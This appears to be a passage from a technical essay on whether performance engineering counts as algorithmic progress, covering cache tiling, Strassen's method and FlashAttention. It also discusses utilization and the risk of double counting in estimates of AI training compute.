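METR also found that current models are strongest where success has a clear numerical measure and feedback is plentiful. Performance engineering fits this description well once someone has chosen the workload and written good tests. Chen and colleagues point out that benchmarks usually provide both. In a company, an engineer must first work out which part of a large system is worth speeding up and what would count as an improvement.

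### Agents in production

Two Google systems try to make this practical for a large company. AlphaEvolve generates many versions of a program with language models and scores them with an automatic evaluator, so it suits problems where a computer can measure success. ECO, described by Liu and colleagues, also decides which code to change, using profiles from Google's entire fleet. It then has a model write the edits, tests them, and monitors the programs after deployment to help catch errors that the tests missed.

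A system like ECO could make small gains worth pursuing. Suppose an optimization costs $200, including the agent's computing time and an engineer's review, instead of $8,000 for two weeks of programming. A 1.1x speedup would then pay for itself within a year on any program with an annual computing bill above $2,200, rather than $88,000. But if an engineer needs a week to check the result properly, most of the saving disappears.

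Programmers do not always do this checking, and they seem to do it less with agents. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a comparison of performance changes submitted to software projects, 324 by agents and 83 by people. Agents mentioned some form of validation in 45.7% of their submissions, and people in 63.6% of theirs. Some contributors may have tested their changes without mentioning it, so the real difference could be smaller or larger.

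Correctness may be less of a problem. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) has agents build on their own earlier code, and 94.3% of 4,068 optimization steps passed the tests. About one in eighteen still failed, too many for a company to deploy the changes without testing them.

### Is AI-written code slower?

Agents can remove inefficiency, but they could also add to it. If code becomes easy to write, programmers may produce much more of it and examine each part less carefully.

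Some evidence suggests that agents write more code than they need. Snorkel AI publishes a ranking of coding agents that includes scores for verbosity and duplicated code. Among nine leading entries, verbosity ranged from 0.16 to 0.38, where lower is better. More effort seemed to reduce verbosity. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 0.23 to 0.16 between its medium and highest effort settings, and Claude Opus 5.5's fell from 0.35 to 0.24. The ranking does not include human programmers, so it cannot be used to judge whether agents are worse than people.

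Verbose code is not necessarily slow, and short code can do a lot of unnecessary work, as in IBM's brokerage benchmark. To find out whether AI-written code runs more slowly than programmers' code, researchers would need to have agents and programmers write the same full-sized applications from the same instructions, then time the applications on the same machine. The optimization benchmarks don't measure this, because the agents are told to make the program fast. Someone who asks only for a working program may get one that is much slower than the same agent could have written.

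## Whether a faster implementation is a better algorithm

Computer scientists disagree about whether making a program faster improves its algorithm, partly because they judge algorithms by different criteria:

- Step count: a better algorithm does the task in fewer steps on an idealized machine, where every step costs the same.
- Data movement: a better algorithm costs less on a machine model that also charges for moving data between a small, fast memory and a large, slow one.
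- Running time: a better algorithm finishes sooner on a particular real computer.

The MIT matrix program improved by a factor of 53,292 in running time but not in step count, because every version does the same 137 billion operations.

### Step counts in 113 families

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, used step counts to measure progress across computer science. From 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers, they assembled 113 families of algorithms. Each family contains the exact methods for one problem, such as sorting by comparison. A new algorithm counted as an improvement only if it was an asymptotic one, meaning that it slowed the growth of the number of steps in the worst case. They calculated its size for an input of size n as:

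improvement = steps of the old algorithm ÷ steps of the new one

One family of algorithms finds the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. Ulf Grenander's brute-force method of 1977 adds up every possible stretch, which takes about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Grenander soon reduced this to n², which counts as a millionfold improvement for a list of a million numbers. Shamos reduced it to n log n, and in 1982 Kadane found a method that takes n steps. Gries published another n-step method later that year, but it did not count as an improvement because its growth rate was the same.

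The comparison with hardware depends heavily on the size of the input.

| Input size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Nearly half the families hardly improved at any of these sizes, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. Sherry and Thompson left out parallel and GPU versions that do the same amount of work, and methods that only save memory. Their hardware rate comes from SPEC integer scores, which partly reflect better compilers. Their comparison therefore counts a little performance engineering as hardware progress and none as algorithmic progress.

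Ignoring constant factors could exaggerate progress if newer algorithms tended to have larger ones, as happens in matrix multiplication. The Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm of 1990 and its successors have excellent growth rates, but their constants are so enormous that Sherry and Thompson knew of no implementations.

To find out how common this is, they compared the first and last algorithm in each family again, this time including the leading constants. Only 11% of the papers gave the number of steps, so they usually worked it out from pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. Counting sort, for example, has a growth rate of n, but its pseudocode contains four loops of n steps each, or 4n in total. They were able to do this for 65% of the families, and the improvements were almost the same as without the constants.

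This is good evidence that asymptotic improvements rarely come with much larger step counts on small inputs, at least in the families that could be checked. But these constants differ from the ones performance engineers reduce. Counting sort keeps a tally of how often each value occurs, and adding one to a tally is a single step in pseudocode, whether the tally is in cache or in main memory. Adding two lists likewise takes n steps with or without vector instructions. The slowest and fastest MIT programs would both have a leading constant of 2, from one multiplication and one addition per pass through the innermost loop.

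### Running times and slow starting points

Estimates of algorithmic progress based on running time can include gains from better implementation. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an earlier draft by Sherry and Thompson, quotes a well-known example from linear programming, a technique for finding the best plan under a set of constraints. One production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold speedup. The quotation attributes a factor of 1,000 to faster processors and 43,000 to better algorithms. If the 43,000 was calculated by dividing the total speedup by the gain in processor speed, it also includes any gain from better-written code.

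John Wentworth's *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* deliberately includes such gains. The post is a response to an OpenAI estimate of algorithmic progress in training neural networks. The estimate was large, but it didn't surprise Wentworth, because he had often seen programs improve this much. The table lists his main examples.

| Change | Gain | What the gain measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
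| Rewriting a biochemical simulation from Python to C | About 100 | Time |
| Rewriting a recommendation program in C | Over 100 | Time |
| Multiplying 1,000 × 1,000 matrices with NumPy instead of Python loops | Over 3,000 | Time |
| Reordering the loops in a word-counting program | 9 million | Operations |
| Reducing a calculation about a person's 500 friends from n⁴ steps to n² | 250,000 | Operations |

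The simulation tracked individual chemical reactions, and Wentworth's professor had suggested running it on a supercomputer. Wentworth instead spent three days rewriting and tuning it in C, and could then get usable results on a laptop in an hour. The recommendation program's running time fell from about a second to less than 10 milliseconds. It still used an exponential-time method, which was tolerable because it had only a handful of data points.

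The word-counting program looked for likely translations by counting how often a French word and an English word appeared in matching sentences. It searched 100,000 sentence pairs for each of 900 million possible word pairs, for a total of 90 trillion checks. With the loops reordered, the program goes through the sentence pairs and counts only the word pairs in them. If each sentence has ten words, a sentence pair contains 100 word pairs, so the program makes 10 million counts.

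Programmers also reorder loops in matrix multiplication, but every order requires the same number of multiplications. Although the edit looks similar in both programs, it reduces the number of steps only in the word-counting program.

Wentworth offers these stories as a reason to take large algorithmic gains seriously, but warns that they do not justify much confidence. They show how far some programs were from good practice, even in a widely used library, rather than how fast the best available methods were improving.

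### What a cache can save

Tiling leaves the number of operations in a matrix multiplication unchanged, so it is only tuning if algorithms are compared by operation count. *I/O Complexity* (Hong and Kung, 1981) introduced a model in which tiling is provably an improvement. The model has a fast memory of M words, representing a cache, and a slow memory of unlimited size. A program can do arithmetic only on numbers in the fast memory. Algorithms are compared by the number of words they move between the two memories, and arithmetic is not counted.

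The model is a game on a diagram of the computation, in which each point is an input or the result of an operation. A red pebble on a point means that its value is in fast memory, and a blue pebble means that it is in slow memory. The player starts with blue pebbles on the inputs and must end with blue pebbles on the outputs, using at most M red pebbles at a time. The player can put a red pebble on a result once all the values it depends on have red pebbles, and this adds nothing to the score. Copying a value from one memory to the other adds one.

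For n × n matrices too large for the fast memory, Hong and Kung proved that the ordinary method needs at least this many transfers, whatever order it does the operations in:

transfers ≥ a constant × n³ ÷ √M

The proof divides the program's run into phases of M transfers each. During a phase, the program can use at most 2M words from A and B, because M can be in the fast memory at the start and M more can arrive. The next step is to limit how many products the program can compute from w words of A and B if they contribute to at most w entries of C:

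- At most √w rows of A can have √w or more of their numbers among the available words. Within one row, the program can use each number from B only once, so these rows allow at most w√w products.
- In every other row, each entry of C can receive fewer than √w products. There are at most w such entries, so these rows also allow at most w√w products.

Setting w to 2M limits each phase to a constant times M√M products. The full multiplication has n³ products, so it needs at least a constant times n³ ÷ (M√M) phases. Each phase makes M transfers, so the total number of transfers is at least a constant times n³ ÷ √M.

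Tiling reaches it, apart from the constant. The first-level cache on the MIT server holds 32 kilobytes, or 4,096 numbers of 8 bytes. Suppose a program uses nearly all of that space for a 64 × 64 block of C. It can then load 64 numbers from A and 64 from B and use them for 4,096 multiply-adds:

128 loads ÷ 4,096 multiply-adds = 1/32 load per multiply-add

A program that reuses nothing needs two loads per multiply-add, so tiling reduces the loads by a factor of 64, which is √4,096. The MIT program used 32 × 32 tiles so that three would fit in the cache, and by the same calculation they reduce the loads by a factor of 32.

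Very little room remains for a better schedule. *A Tight I/O Lower Bound for Matrix Multiplication* (2017) cites a proof that the constant is at least 1.84, and the 64 × 64 scheme's constant is about 2. Kwasniewski, Kabić and colleagues (2019) designed a schedule that comes within 0.03% of the optimum for 10 megabytes of fast memory.

Other tasks gain less from a cache. For the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into frequencies, Hong and Kung proved that a cache of M words saves a factor of at most on the order of log M. With 4,096 words, that is about 12, compared with 64 for matrix multiplication.

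Real caches move whole lines instead of single words. Gu, in *I/O (Cache) Efficiency*, a lecture on algorithm engineering, adds this to the model. If a line holds L words, the number of lines moved for large matrices grows as follows:

| Program | Lines moved, up to a constant |
| --- | --- |
| Plain loops | n³ |
| Interchanged loops | n³ ÷ L |
| Tiled loops | n³ ÷ (L√M) |

Interchanging the loops therefore also counts as an improvement, but only if the model includes cache lines. On the MIT server, where L is 8, it should save a factor of about 8.

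The savings can be much smaller than the model predicts. In measurements that Gu reproduces from the MIT course, tiling reduced misses in the last-level cache 21-fold but misses in the first-level cache by only about a third, and the program ran 1.7 times as fast. The model assumes a cache can keep any line in any slot, which real caches cannot do, and it ignores the time the processor spends on arithmetic.

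### Strassen's method

Strassen's 1969 method for multiplying matrices reduces the number of operations, but it often fails to save time. With each matrix cut into quarters, the ordinary method multiplies eight pairs of blocks and does four additions, while Strassen's gets the same result with seven multiplications and 18 additions. Multiplying two large blocks takes far more work than adding them, so for large enough matrices, saving one multiplication outweighs the 14 extra additions. Applying the method recursively to the seven block multiplications reduces the growth rate from n³ to about n^2.81.

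For the matrices in the MIT example, using Strassen's method and switching to the ordinary method at 16 × 16 blocks would reduce the number of operations from 137 billion to about 55 billion. But the extra additions in Strassen's method require the program to read and store many intermediate matrices. *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures* (2025) calculates that the method needs fewer operations for n × n matrices from n = 16 upward. In the CPU and GPU implementations it cites, the size at which the method started to save time ranged from n = 896 to n = 20,000.

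In theory, Strassen's method can also move less data. Papp, Sobczyk and Zouzias (2026), in *Approaching I/O-optimality for Approximate Attention*, note that methods of this kind can need fewer transfers than the ordinary method, but that many are impractical.

Dayton and Baker (2026), in *Part of the Strassen algorithm can speed up matrix multiplication*, give up the better growth rate to save memory. Their Partial Strassen algorithm applies the trick again to only four of the seven smaller multiplications and does the other three in the ordinary way. Let f be its cost as a share of the ordinary method's, ignoring additions. Each smaller multiplication is an eighth of the original work, so with unlimited repetition:

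f = (4f + 3) ÷ 8, which gives f = 0.75

With three rounds, the formula gives 78%. Dayton and Baker measured a running time 80% as long as a standard matrix library's, for large matrices on a single thread. The program needs memory for 2.25n² numbers regardless of the number of rounds, whereas the memory needed by a straightforward version of Strassen's method grows by a factor of 1.75 with each round.

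Partial Strassen does fewer operations and takes less time, but its step count still grows as n³. Sherry and Thompson's rules would therefore not count it as an improvement, though they would count the Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm, which nobody has implemented. A definition based on exact step counts would avoid this problem but would be harder to apply to hundreds of papers.

### FlashAttention

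FlashAttention takes more steps than the method it replaced but finishes much sooner. It computes attention, the part of a language model that combines information from different positions in a text. For N positions, the program starts with three matrices, Q, K and V, each with N rows and d columns. It multiplies Q by the transpose of K to get an N × N table of scores. Softmax then turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the row's total. The program uses these weights to average the rows of V.

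Standard attention programs wrote the N × N tables to the GPU's main memory and read them back. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by working on tiles small enough for the fast memory on the chip. Softmax makes this difficult because each weight depends on the total for the whole row. For each row, FlashAttention keeps the largest score so far, the running total and a provisional output. It updates these with each new tile, rescaling earlier results where necessary. Training also requires a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model and needs the attention weights again. FlashAttention recomputes them from Q and K because this takes less time than storing and fetching them.

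Dao and colleagues compared the two methods on an NVIDIA A100 GPU, using the dimensions of a medium-sized GPT-2 model and 1,024 positions.

| | Standard | FlashAttention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic (billion FLOP) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Data moved to and from GPU memory (gigabytes) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic than standard attention but ran 5.7 times as fast. Its step count also grows as N², and its exact count is higher, so it is not a better algorithm by either asymptotic or exact step count.

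FlashAttention is a clear improvement in data movement. The standard method needs on the order of N² + Nd transfers, while FlashAttention needs on the order of N²d² ÷ M. With d = 64 and room for about 50,000 numbers in fast memory, d² ÷ M is about 1/12, which is close to the ninefold reduction in the table. *The I/O Complexity of Attention, or How Optimal is Flash Attention?* (Saha and Ye, 2024) proves that when M is at least d², no exact method can improve on FlashAttention's transfer count by more than a constant factor, even with fast matrix multiplication.

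Many researchers had instead tried to speed up attention by reducing the step count, using approximate methods whose steps grow in proportion to N, or nearly so. According to Dao and colleagues, many of these methods were no faster than standard attention in practice, partly because their designers had overlooked the time memory access takes. Some did become faster than FlashAttention beyond about 1,000 positions, so the growth rate still matters for long texts. Step counts and data movement can also improve together. Papp and colleagues analyze an approximate method in which both grow almost in proportion to N, though only if the numbers in the matrices are small enough.

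### Each new chip changes the answer

FlashAttention's successors show how much running time depends on the chip. An A100 can reach 312 trillion FLOP/s in matrix multiplication but only 19.5 trillion in other 32-bit arithmetic, so an operation outside matrix multiplication takes 16 times as long (Dao, 2023). *FlashAttention-2* therefore rearranged the softmax calculation to need fewer of these operations. Counting steps or data transfers would not properly measure the benefit of this change. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah et al., 2024) was another 1.5 to 2 times faster, partly because it used new hardware features that let different parts of the chip work at the same time.

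On NVIDIA's B200, the bottleneck moved again. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention-4*, report that the chip does matrix multiplication about twice as fast as its predecessor but computes exponentials no faster per clock cycle. For a typical tile, with 128 rows each of Q and K and d = 128, each part of a processing unit needs this many cycles:

matrix multiplication: 4 × 128³ ÷ 8,192 = 1,024

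exponentials: 128² ÷ 16 = 1,024

On the older chip, matrix multiplication would have taken 2,048 cycles, leaving plenty of time to compute exponentials alongside it. The newer chip leaves less time, so FlashAttention-4 calculates some exponentials with ordinary multiplications and additions, again doing more arithmetic to finish sooner. It reached 1,613 trillion FLOP/s, or 71% of peak, and was up to 1.3 times as fast as NVIDIA's library.

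In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) improved on that by an average of 7.3%, though one of the four kinds of calculation they tested became 1.5% slower. In a profile of one of their kernels, the matrix units were busy for 2,048 of every 2,125 cycles, so removing all the idle time would make it only 3.7% faster. They also note that a newer chip, the B300, computes exponentials twice as fast. A faster way to calculate exponentials would therefore help less there.

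Tiling attention has remained useful on all these chips, but the detailed changes haven't stayed useful for as long, because each one addresses a bottleneck that the next chip may not have.

### Translation, indexes and lower precision

Translating a program from Python to C doesn't change the number of steps if a step is one operation in the pseudocode. If a step is one machine instruction, the C program takes far fewer, because it avoids the interpreter's lookups and type checks. But that overhead comes from how Python runs, and it slows almost any program written in it. If removing it counted as a better algorithm for multiplying matrices, it would also have to count as a better algorithm for sorting lists and simulating cells.

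Adding a database index satisfies all three criteria when the table is large. Without an index, finding one customer among a million may require checking every row. With a sorted index, a program can repeatedly halve the range and find the customer in about 20 comparisons. Data movement falls by a smaller factor than the number of steps, because a scan reads neighboring data and uses whole cache lines. If each line holds eight keys, the scan moves 125,000 lines and the search moves at most 20. Databases commonly reduce transfers further by storing hundreds of keys in each index block, so three reads are enough for a million rows. The index takes up space, and the database has to update it when the data changes, so it can slow down a small or constantly changing table.

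Wentworth thinks adding an index is probably the most common algorithmic improvement in software engineering, and that it often speeds code up by a factor of thousands. He also claims that asymptotic improvements are usually either useless or worth a factor of 1,000 or more. Indexes fit this claim well, but Strassen's method is an exception because one round of it removes at most an eighth of the multiplication work.

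Lower precision raises a different problem, because it changes the result. A program that switches from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers does the same number of operations and moves the same number of words, but half as many bytes. It often runs faster, especially on chips with special circuits for short numbers. The new program is a legitimate improvement as long as its error stays within the limit the task allows, which rules it out for tasks that require 32-bit accuracy. FlashAttention-3 uses 8-bit numbers, and its method reduced the numerical error by a factor of 2.6 compared with a standard way of shortening numbers to 8 bits. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) reports that with 4-bit numbers, the matrix products become fast enough that softmax limits the speed.

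The table applies each criterion to all seven changes.

| Change | Fewer steps | Less data movement | Less time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python to C | No | No, in the usual analysis | Yes, 18 times as fast in the MIT example |
| Interchanging matrix loops | No | Yes, if the model has cache lines | Yes, 6.5 times as fast |
| Tiling (cache blocking) | No | Yes, by a factor of about √M | Yes, 1.7 times as fast |
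| Strassen's method | Yes | Yes, in theory | Only for large matrices |
| Database index | Yes | Yes | Yes, for large tables |
| Lower precision | No | Only in bytes | Usually, but the result changes |
| FlashAttention | No, 13% more | Yes, about 9 times less | Yes, 5.7 times as fast |

### Narrow and broad definitions

A narrow definition counts only reductions in the number of steps. Its main advantage is that the gains do not depend on a particular computer. Kadane's method takes n steps on any ordinary machine, and its lead over the n² method grows with the length of the list. The narrow definition also separates better methods from faster hardware, so a historian can multiply the gains from each without counting anything twice. It measures how much research has reduced the work that a task requires.

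Slow baselines remain a problem. Sherry and Thompson start each family with its first algorithm, which is often brute force. For a list of a million numbers, the methods for finding the largest sum improved a trillionfold, but a factor of a million comes from starting with a method that its inventor soon replaced.

The case for a broad definition, which counts any reduction in running time, is that users care about how long they wait and how much their machines cost. A definition that excludes FlashAttention but includes an algorithm too slow to implement is of little use to them. Nearly half of Sherry and Thompson's algorithm families hardly improved by step count, in some cases because the best method was already known. For exact solutions to those problems, almost any further speedup has to come from better code or hardware. The broad definition is suited to measuring how much sooner a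 particular user can get a result on a particular machine.

A broad measure of algorithmic progress, one that counts faster implementations, gives figures that are hard to compare or add up because they depend on the baseline and the machine. Dao and colleagues report that FlashAttention trained GPT-2 three times as fast as two common implementations, but trained BERT-large only 15% faster than an existing speed record. A broad measure is therefore useful only if it is reported with the baseline and the hardware. This matters for estimates of effective compute in AI, which multiply training compute by gains in efficiency.

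For people who design algorithms, counting data movement is a reasonable middle ground between counting steps and measuring running time. Tiling and FlashAttention count as better algorithms by this measure because they reduce data movement on any machine with a small fast memory. Translating Python into a faster language doesn't count, and neither do tricks that work on only one chip. Data movement would also have been a better guide than step counts for researchers trying to speed up attention on GPUs.

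None of these definitions settles whether an improvement has to be new. Programmers have known about database indexes for decades, so a history of algorithms should count the invention once, while a company that wants to know why its computing costs fell should count every index its developers add. Most of Wentworth's examples also apply known techniques. They are good evidence of how much speed programmers can gain from existing knowledge, but much weaker evidence of how quickly that knowledge is growing.

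## Utilization and double counting in AI training

Estimates of AI progress also depend on whether researchers count steps or measure time. Some researchers count the operations it takes to train a model, which leaves out performance engineering, while others include it by counting anything that makes training cheaper. Both approaches are reasonable, but someone who combines their results can easily count the same gain twice.

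### Four factors

We can write the amount of training that an AI developer gets as a product of four factors:

effective compute = money × peak operations per dollar × utilization × efficiency of algorithms and data

The first two factors give the number of operations that the developer's chips could do at peak. Multiplying this by utilization gives the training compute, which is the number of operations the chips actually do. The last factor compares the developer's methods and data with an older reference. If it is 3, the older methods and data would need three times as many operations to produce an equally capable model.

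Suppose a company spends $1 million on chips that offer 10¹⁸ operations per dollar. The chips could do 10²⁴ operations at peak, and they do 4 × 10²³ at 40% utilization. If the company's methods are three times as efficient as the reference, its effective compute is 1.2 × 10²⁴.

Performance engineering mainly raises utilization, for example through faster kernels or a better division of work among chips. Utilization cannot exceed 100%, so a company at 40% can gain at most a factor of 2.5 on the same chips.

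Epoch AI estimates that spending grows 3.5-fold a year, chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold, and training compute fivefold. The first two multiply to 5.2, so they account for all the growth in compute. These estimates are too rough to rule out a small trend in utilization, but they do rule out a large one.

### Counting operations

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured part of the last factor. They calculated how many operations it took to train later networks to the same accuracy as AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. For each network, they multiplied the operations per image by the number of images in the training set and the number of passes through it. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed one twenty-second as many passes and half as many operations per pass, a 44-fold improvement, equivalent to efficiency doubling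 every 16 months.

Like any speedup, the result depends on the baseline. AlexNet came within half a percentage point of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped training then, the measured improvement would have been 30-fold.

Hernandez and Brown's method counts operations, so it doesn't measure gains from doing the same operations faster. They list higher utilization, better kernels and lower-precision numbers among the gains they left out. They contrast their measure with DawnBench, a contest that recorded the cost of training in dollars. The cost of reaching a higher level of accuracy fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60, while the number of operations needed for that accuracy had fallen only about 10-fold in four years. We can't attribute the whole difference to performance engineering, because the dollar figure also reflects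 better chips and cheaper cloud services, and the first entry may have been poorly tuned.

Effective compute includes gains in utilization even when the efficiency factor excludes them. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the largest training runs used 300,000 times as much compute in 2018 as in 2012, and that efficiency had improved 25-fold by then. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. If engineers raise utilization, the same chips do more operations in the same time, so the gain is already part of the 300,000 and is counted once, as long as the compute figure measures operations actually done and not just the number of chips.

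### Amodei's compute multipliers

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses a broader measure in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), where he describes improvements as "compute multipliers". With a multiplier of 2, a company can get for $5 million a result that used to cost $10 million. The improvement can be a new model architecture or a change that uses the chips more efficiently for the same model. Amodei adds that newer chips have the same effect.

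The essay cites a rate of 1.68-fold a year from a 2020 paper by Amodei's team, which matches Hernandez and Brown's 16-month doubling time. Amodei thinks progress has probably become much faster since then, and notes that the old figure left out efficiency and hardware. He guesses that the rate for 2025 is about fourfold a year.

This is a sensible measure for a company that wants to know what its next model will cost. It becomes a problem when someone multiplies it by the growth in training compute, which already includes utilization and better chips. The essay does not specify whether the fourfold guess includes new hardware. If it does, and hardware improves 1.49-fold a year, the remaining improvement is:

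4 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 2.7

Counting the hardware twice for five years would then inflate an estimate of effective compute 7.3-fold.

### Byrnes's ceiling argument

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that this kind of confusion is common. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) separates "optimizations" from improvements in learning algorithms and data. Optimizations are changes tailored to particular chips and a particular training setup, such as FlashAttention, better ways of spreading work across chips, and storing numbers in fewer bits.

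Byrnes guesses that optimizations could make a hasty first version 20 times as efficient, and that perhaps a factor of 3 would still remain to be gained many months later. But optimizations can't keep providing a factor of 10 every two years, because the headroom is finite. Utilization can't exceed 100%, and a number can't be shorter than one bit.

Byrnes also takes Amodei's essay to imply at least a 3,000-fold improvement in seven years, and doubts that known advances add up to that much. Apart from the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, Byrnes credits better learning algorithms with less than a 10-fold gain since 2018. This part of the argument is weaker because, as one reader objected, Amodei offered the fourfold rate as a guess about the present and did not apply it to all seven years. Byrnes also admits having no experience training language models. The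 ceiling argument does not depend on the 3,000-fold or 10-fold figures, since it follows from the definition of utilization.

### One gain counted twice

Byrnes illustrates double counting with a company that trains at 60% utilization and then buys more chips. Moving data between chips is harder in the larger cluster, so utilization falls to 40%. Engineers then rewrite the software and bring utilization back to 60%. The table assumes the company doubled its chips.

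| Stage | Peak speed | Utilization | Speed achieved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old cluster | 1 | 60% | 0.6 |
| New cluster, old software | 2 | 40% | 0.8 |
| New cluster, new software | 2 | 60% | 1.2 |

The engineers made training 1.5 times as fast. Over the whole year, though, speed exactly doubled, and the purchase of chips accounts for all of it. A full account includes both the fall in utilization and the recovery:

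2 × (40 ÷ 60) × (60 ÷ 40) = 2

The mistake is to record the doubling of chips and the engineers' factor of 1.5 but forget the fall between them, which gives 3.

Without the engineers' work, doubling the number of chips would have made training only 1.33 times as fast, rather than twice as fast. A manager deciding whether to hire them should therefore count their work as a 1.5-fold gain, while a forecaster multiplying yearly trends should record no change in utilization. Schardl's matrix program followed the same pattern on the newer MIT server.

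In Byrnes's second example, a company buys chips that do arithmetic faster on shorter numbers. Its engineers adapt the training program so that the shorter numbers hardly harm the model, and costs fall by a factor of 1.3. Byrnes would assign this gain to hardware, because the new chips have a higher peak speed per dollar.

Whether to count the gain from lower-precision number formats as software progress depends on how the forecaster measures hardware. Epoch AI's hardware factor of 1.49 excludes that gain, so a forecaster who uses it has to count that gain elsewhere. A hardware factor based on ordinary peak FLOP/s already includes the gain, so also counting it as software progress would count it twice.

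### Utilization in large training runs

In an earlier version of his post, Byrnes suggested that optimizations had contributed a factor of up to 20. A commenter objected that utilization in published training runs had varied by less than a factor of 2 in six years. The first five rows below are the commenter's figures, and the last two follow from the records of the NanoGPT speedrun contest.

| Training run | Year | Chips | Utilization |
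| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Megatron-LM | 2019 | 1 V100 | 30% |
| PaLM | 2022 | 6,000 TPU v4 | 46% |
| MegaScale | 2024 | 12,000 GPUs | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 16,000 H100 | 38–43% |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | 32,000 H100 | 39% |
| Speedrun baseline | 2024 | 8 H100 | about 35% |
| Speedrun record | 2025 | 8 H100 | about 38% |

The speedrun figures use a standard rule of thumb, that training takes about six operations for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and each token (a word or piece of a word). According to *modded-nanogpt*, the contest's code repository, the baseline took 45 minutes and 10 billion tokens, and a later version took 3 minutes and 0.73 billion. The later version has about 124 million parameters, so it did:

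6 × 124 million × 0.73 billion ≈ 5.4 × 10¹⁷ operations

At the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, eight chips could do 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 3 minutes, so utilization was about 38%. The rule ignores some of the arithmetic in attention, so the true figures are probably a little higher.

The commenter's arithmetic is right, since 55 is about 1.8 times 30, but the runs are not closely comparable. The 2019 figure comes from a single chip, which loses no time communicating with others. The Llama 4 figure is measured against the H100's peak speed on 16-bit numbers. The H100 can work twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so for a run that mostly uses them, 39% of the 16-bit peak is only about 20% of what the chips could do.

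Even so, the large runs show no upward trend after 2022. This counts against a 20-fold contribution to yearly progress, and Byrnes dropped that claim when revising the post. Engineers still had to make each chip do ten times as much useful work, while coordinating thousands of chips, to keep utilization from falling. A program at 30% utilization on a V100 does about 38 trillion operations per second, while one at 39% on an H100 does about 386 trillion.

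### The falling cost of GPT-2

The cost of matching GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI trained in 2019, gives a way to estimate all the factors together. Willison (2026) quotes a comparison by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who wrote nanochat, a program for training small chatbots. OpenAI trained GPT-2 for 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices at $8 an hour each, for a total of about $43,000. Nanochat trains a model with a slightly higher score on a set of 22 tests in about three hours on eight H100s, for about $73. The cost of reaching GPT-2's score therefore fell roughly 600-fold in seven years.

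Byrnes suggests the following split, as a guess and without having checked it in detail:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (optimizations) × 8 (better data) = 600

In this split, optimizations account for 1.3 of the 9.2 doublings. The factor for data is large partly because the tests measure knowledge and reasoning. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat uses carefully selected educational text.

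*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (Gundlach, 2026) reaches a similar figure for optimizations from a different comparison. Karpathy's 2024 program reproduced the largest GPT-2 model for $672, while the original cost between $43,000 and $50,000. Hardware with the same peak performance had become about 10 times cheaper, and the new program needed about a third as many operations. Those two changes would reduce the cost to about $1,400–1,700, which leaves a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 for better utilization and similar gains. Gundlach gives this factor as 2.25.

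This is weak confirmation, because Gundlach thinks the inputs could be wrong by a factor of four. The result also depends on which peak one uses. The hardware estimate assumes 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for an H100, its peak for 8-bit numbers. The 16-bit peak, the usual standard for training in 2024, is half as high. With that figure, the hardware improvement falls to about 5.5-fold and the factor left for software optimizations doubles to about 4.5, even though the two training runs are the same.

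### What the speedrun records show

The speedrun is a cleaner test because every contestant uses eight H100s and the same text. The model must reach a fixed loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. METR (2026) classified the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

Nearly all of this came from doing fewer operations. By the time the record reached 3 minutes, training was 15 times as fast and used 13.7 times fewer tokens. Gundlach had AI models estimate the operations behind each record and found that everything else contributed a factor of about 1.1 over the whole contest. If utilization started at 35%, that factor would put it at about 38% in 2026 as well.

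The factor of 1.1 is a net figure, so it doesn't show all the gains from engineering. According to Byrnes, one contestant made training 9% faster just by installing a newer version of PyTorch, which would account for nearly all of that factor. Contestants also wrote faster kernels and used 8-bit numbers in part of the model. Unless the estimate is too low, other changes must have reduced utilization and cancelled these gains. For example, a new training method might need far fewer tokens but be harder to run efficiently.

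Some records are hard to place in either category. For one, contestants adopted FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool that generates fast kernels for different attention patterns, and made training about 30% faster. The tool makes it practical for each position in a text to use information only from selected positions, so the model does less arithmetic. That saving counts as algorithmic progress if progress is measured in operations, but contestants needed a fast kernel to benefit from it.

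The contest also started from a well-tuned program that already used FlashAttention and combined small steps into larger kernels. The program ran at 35% utilization, so raising utilization could speed it up by at most a factor of 2.9. The contest resembles a version of the MIT case study that starts with a tuned library instead of Python loops.

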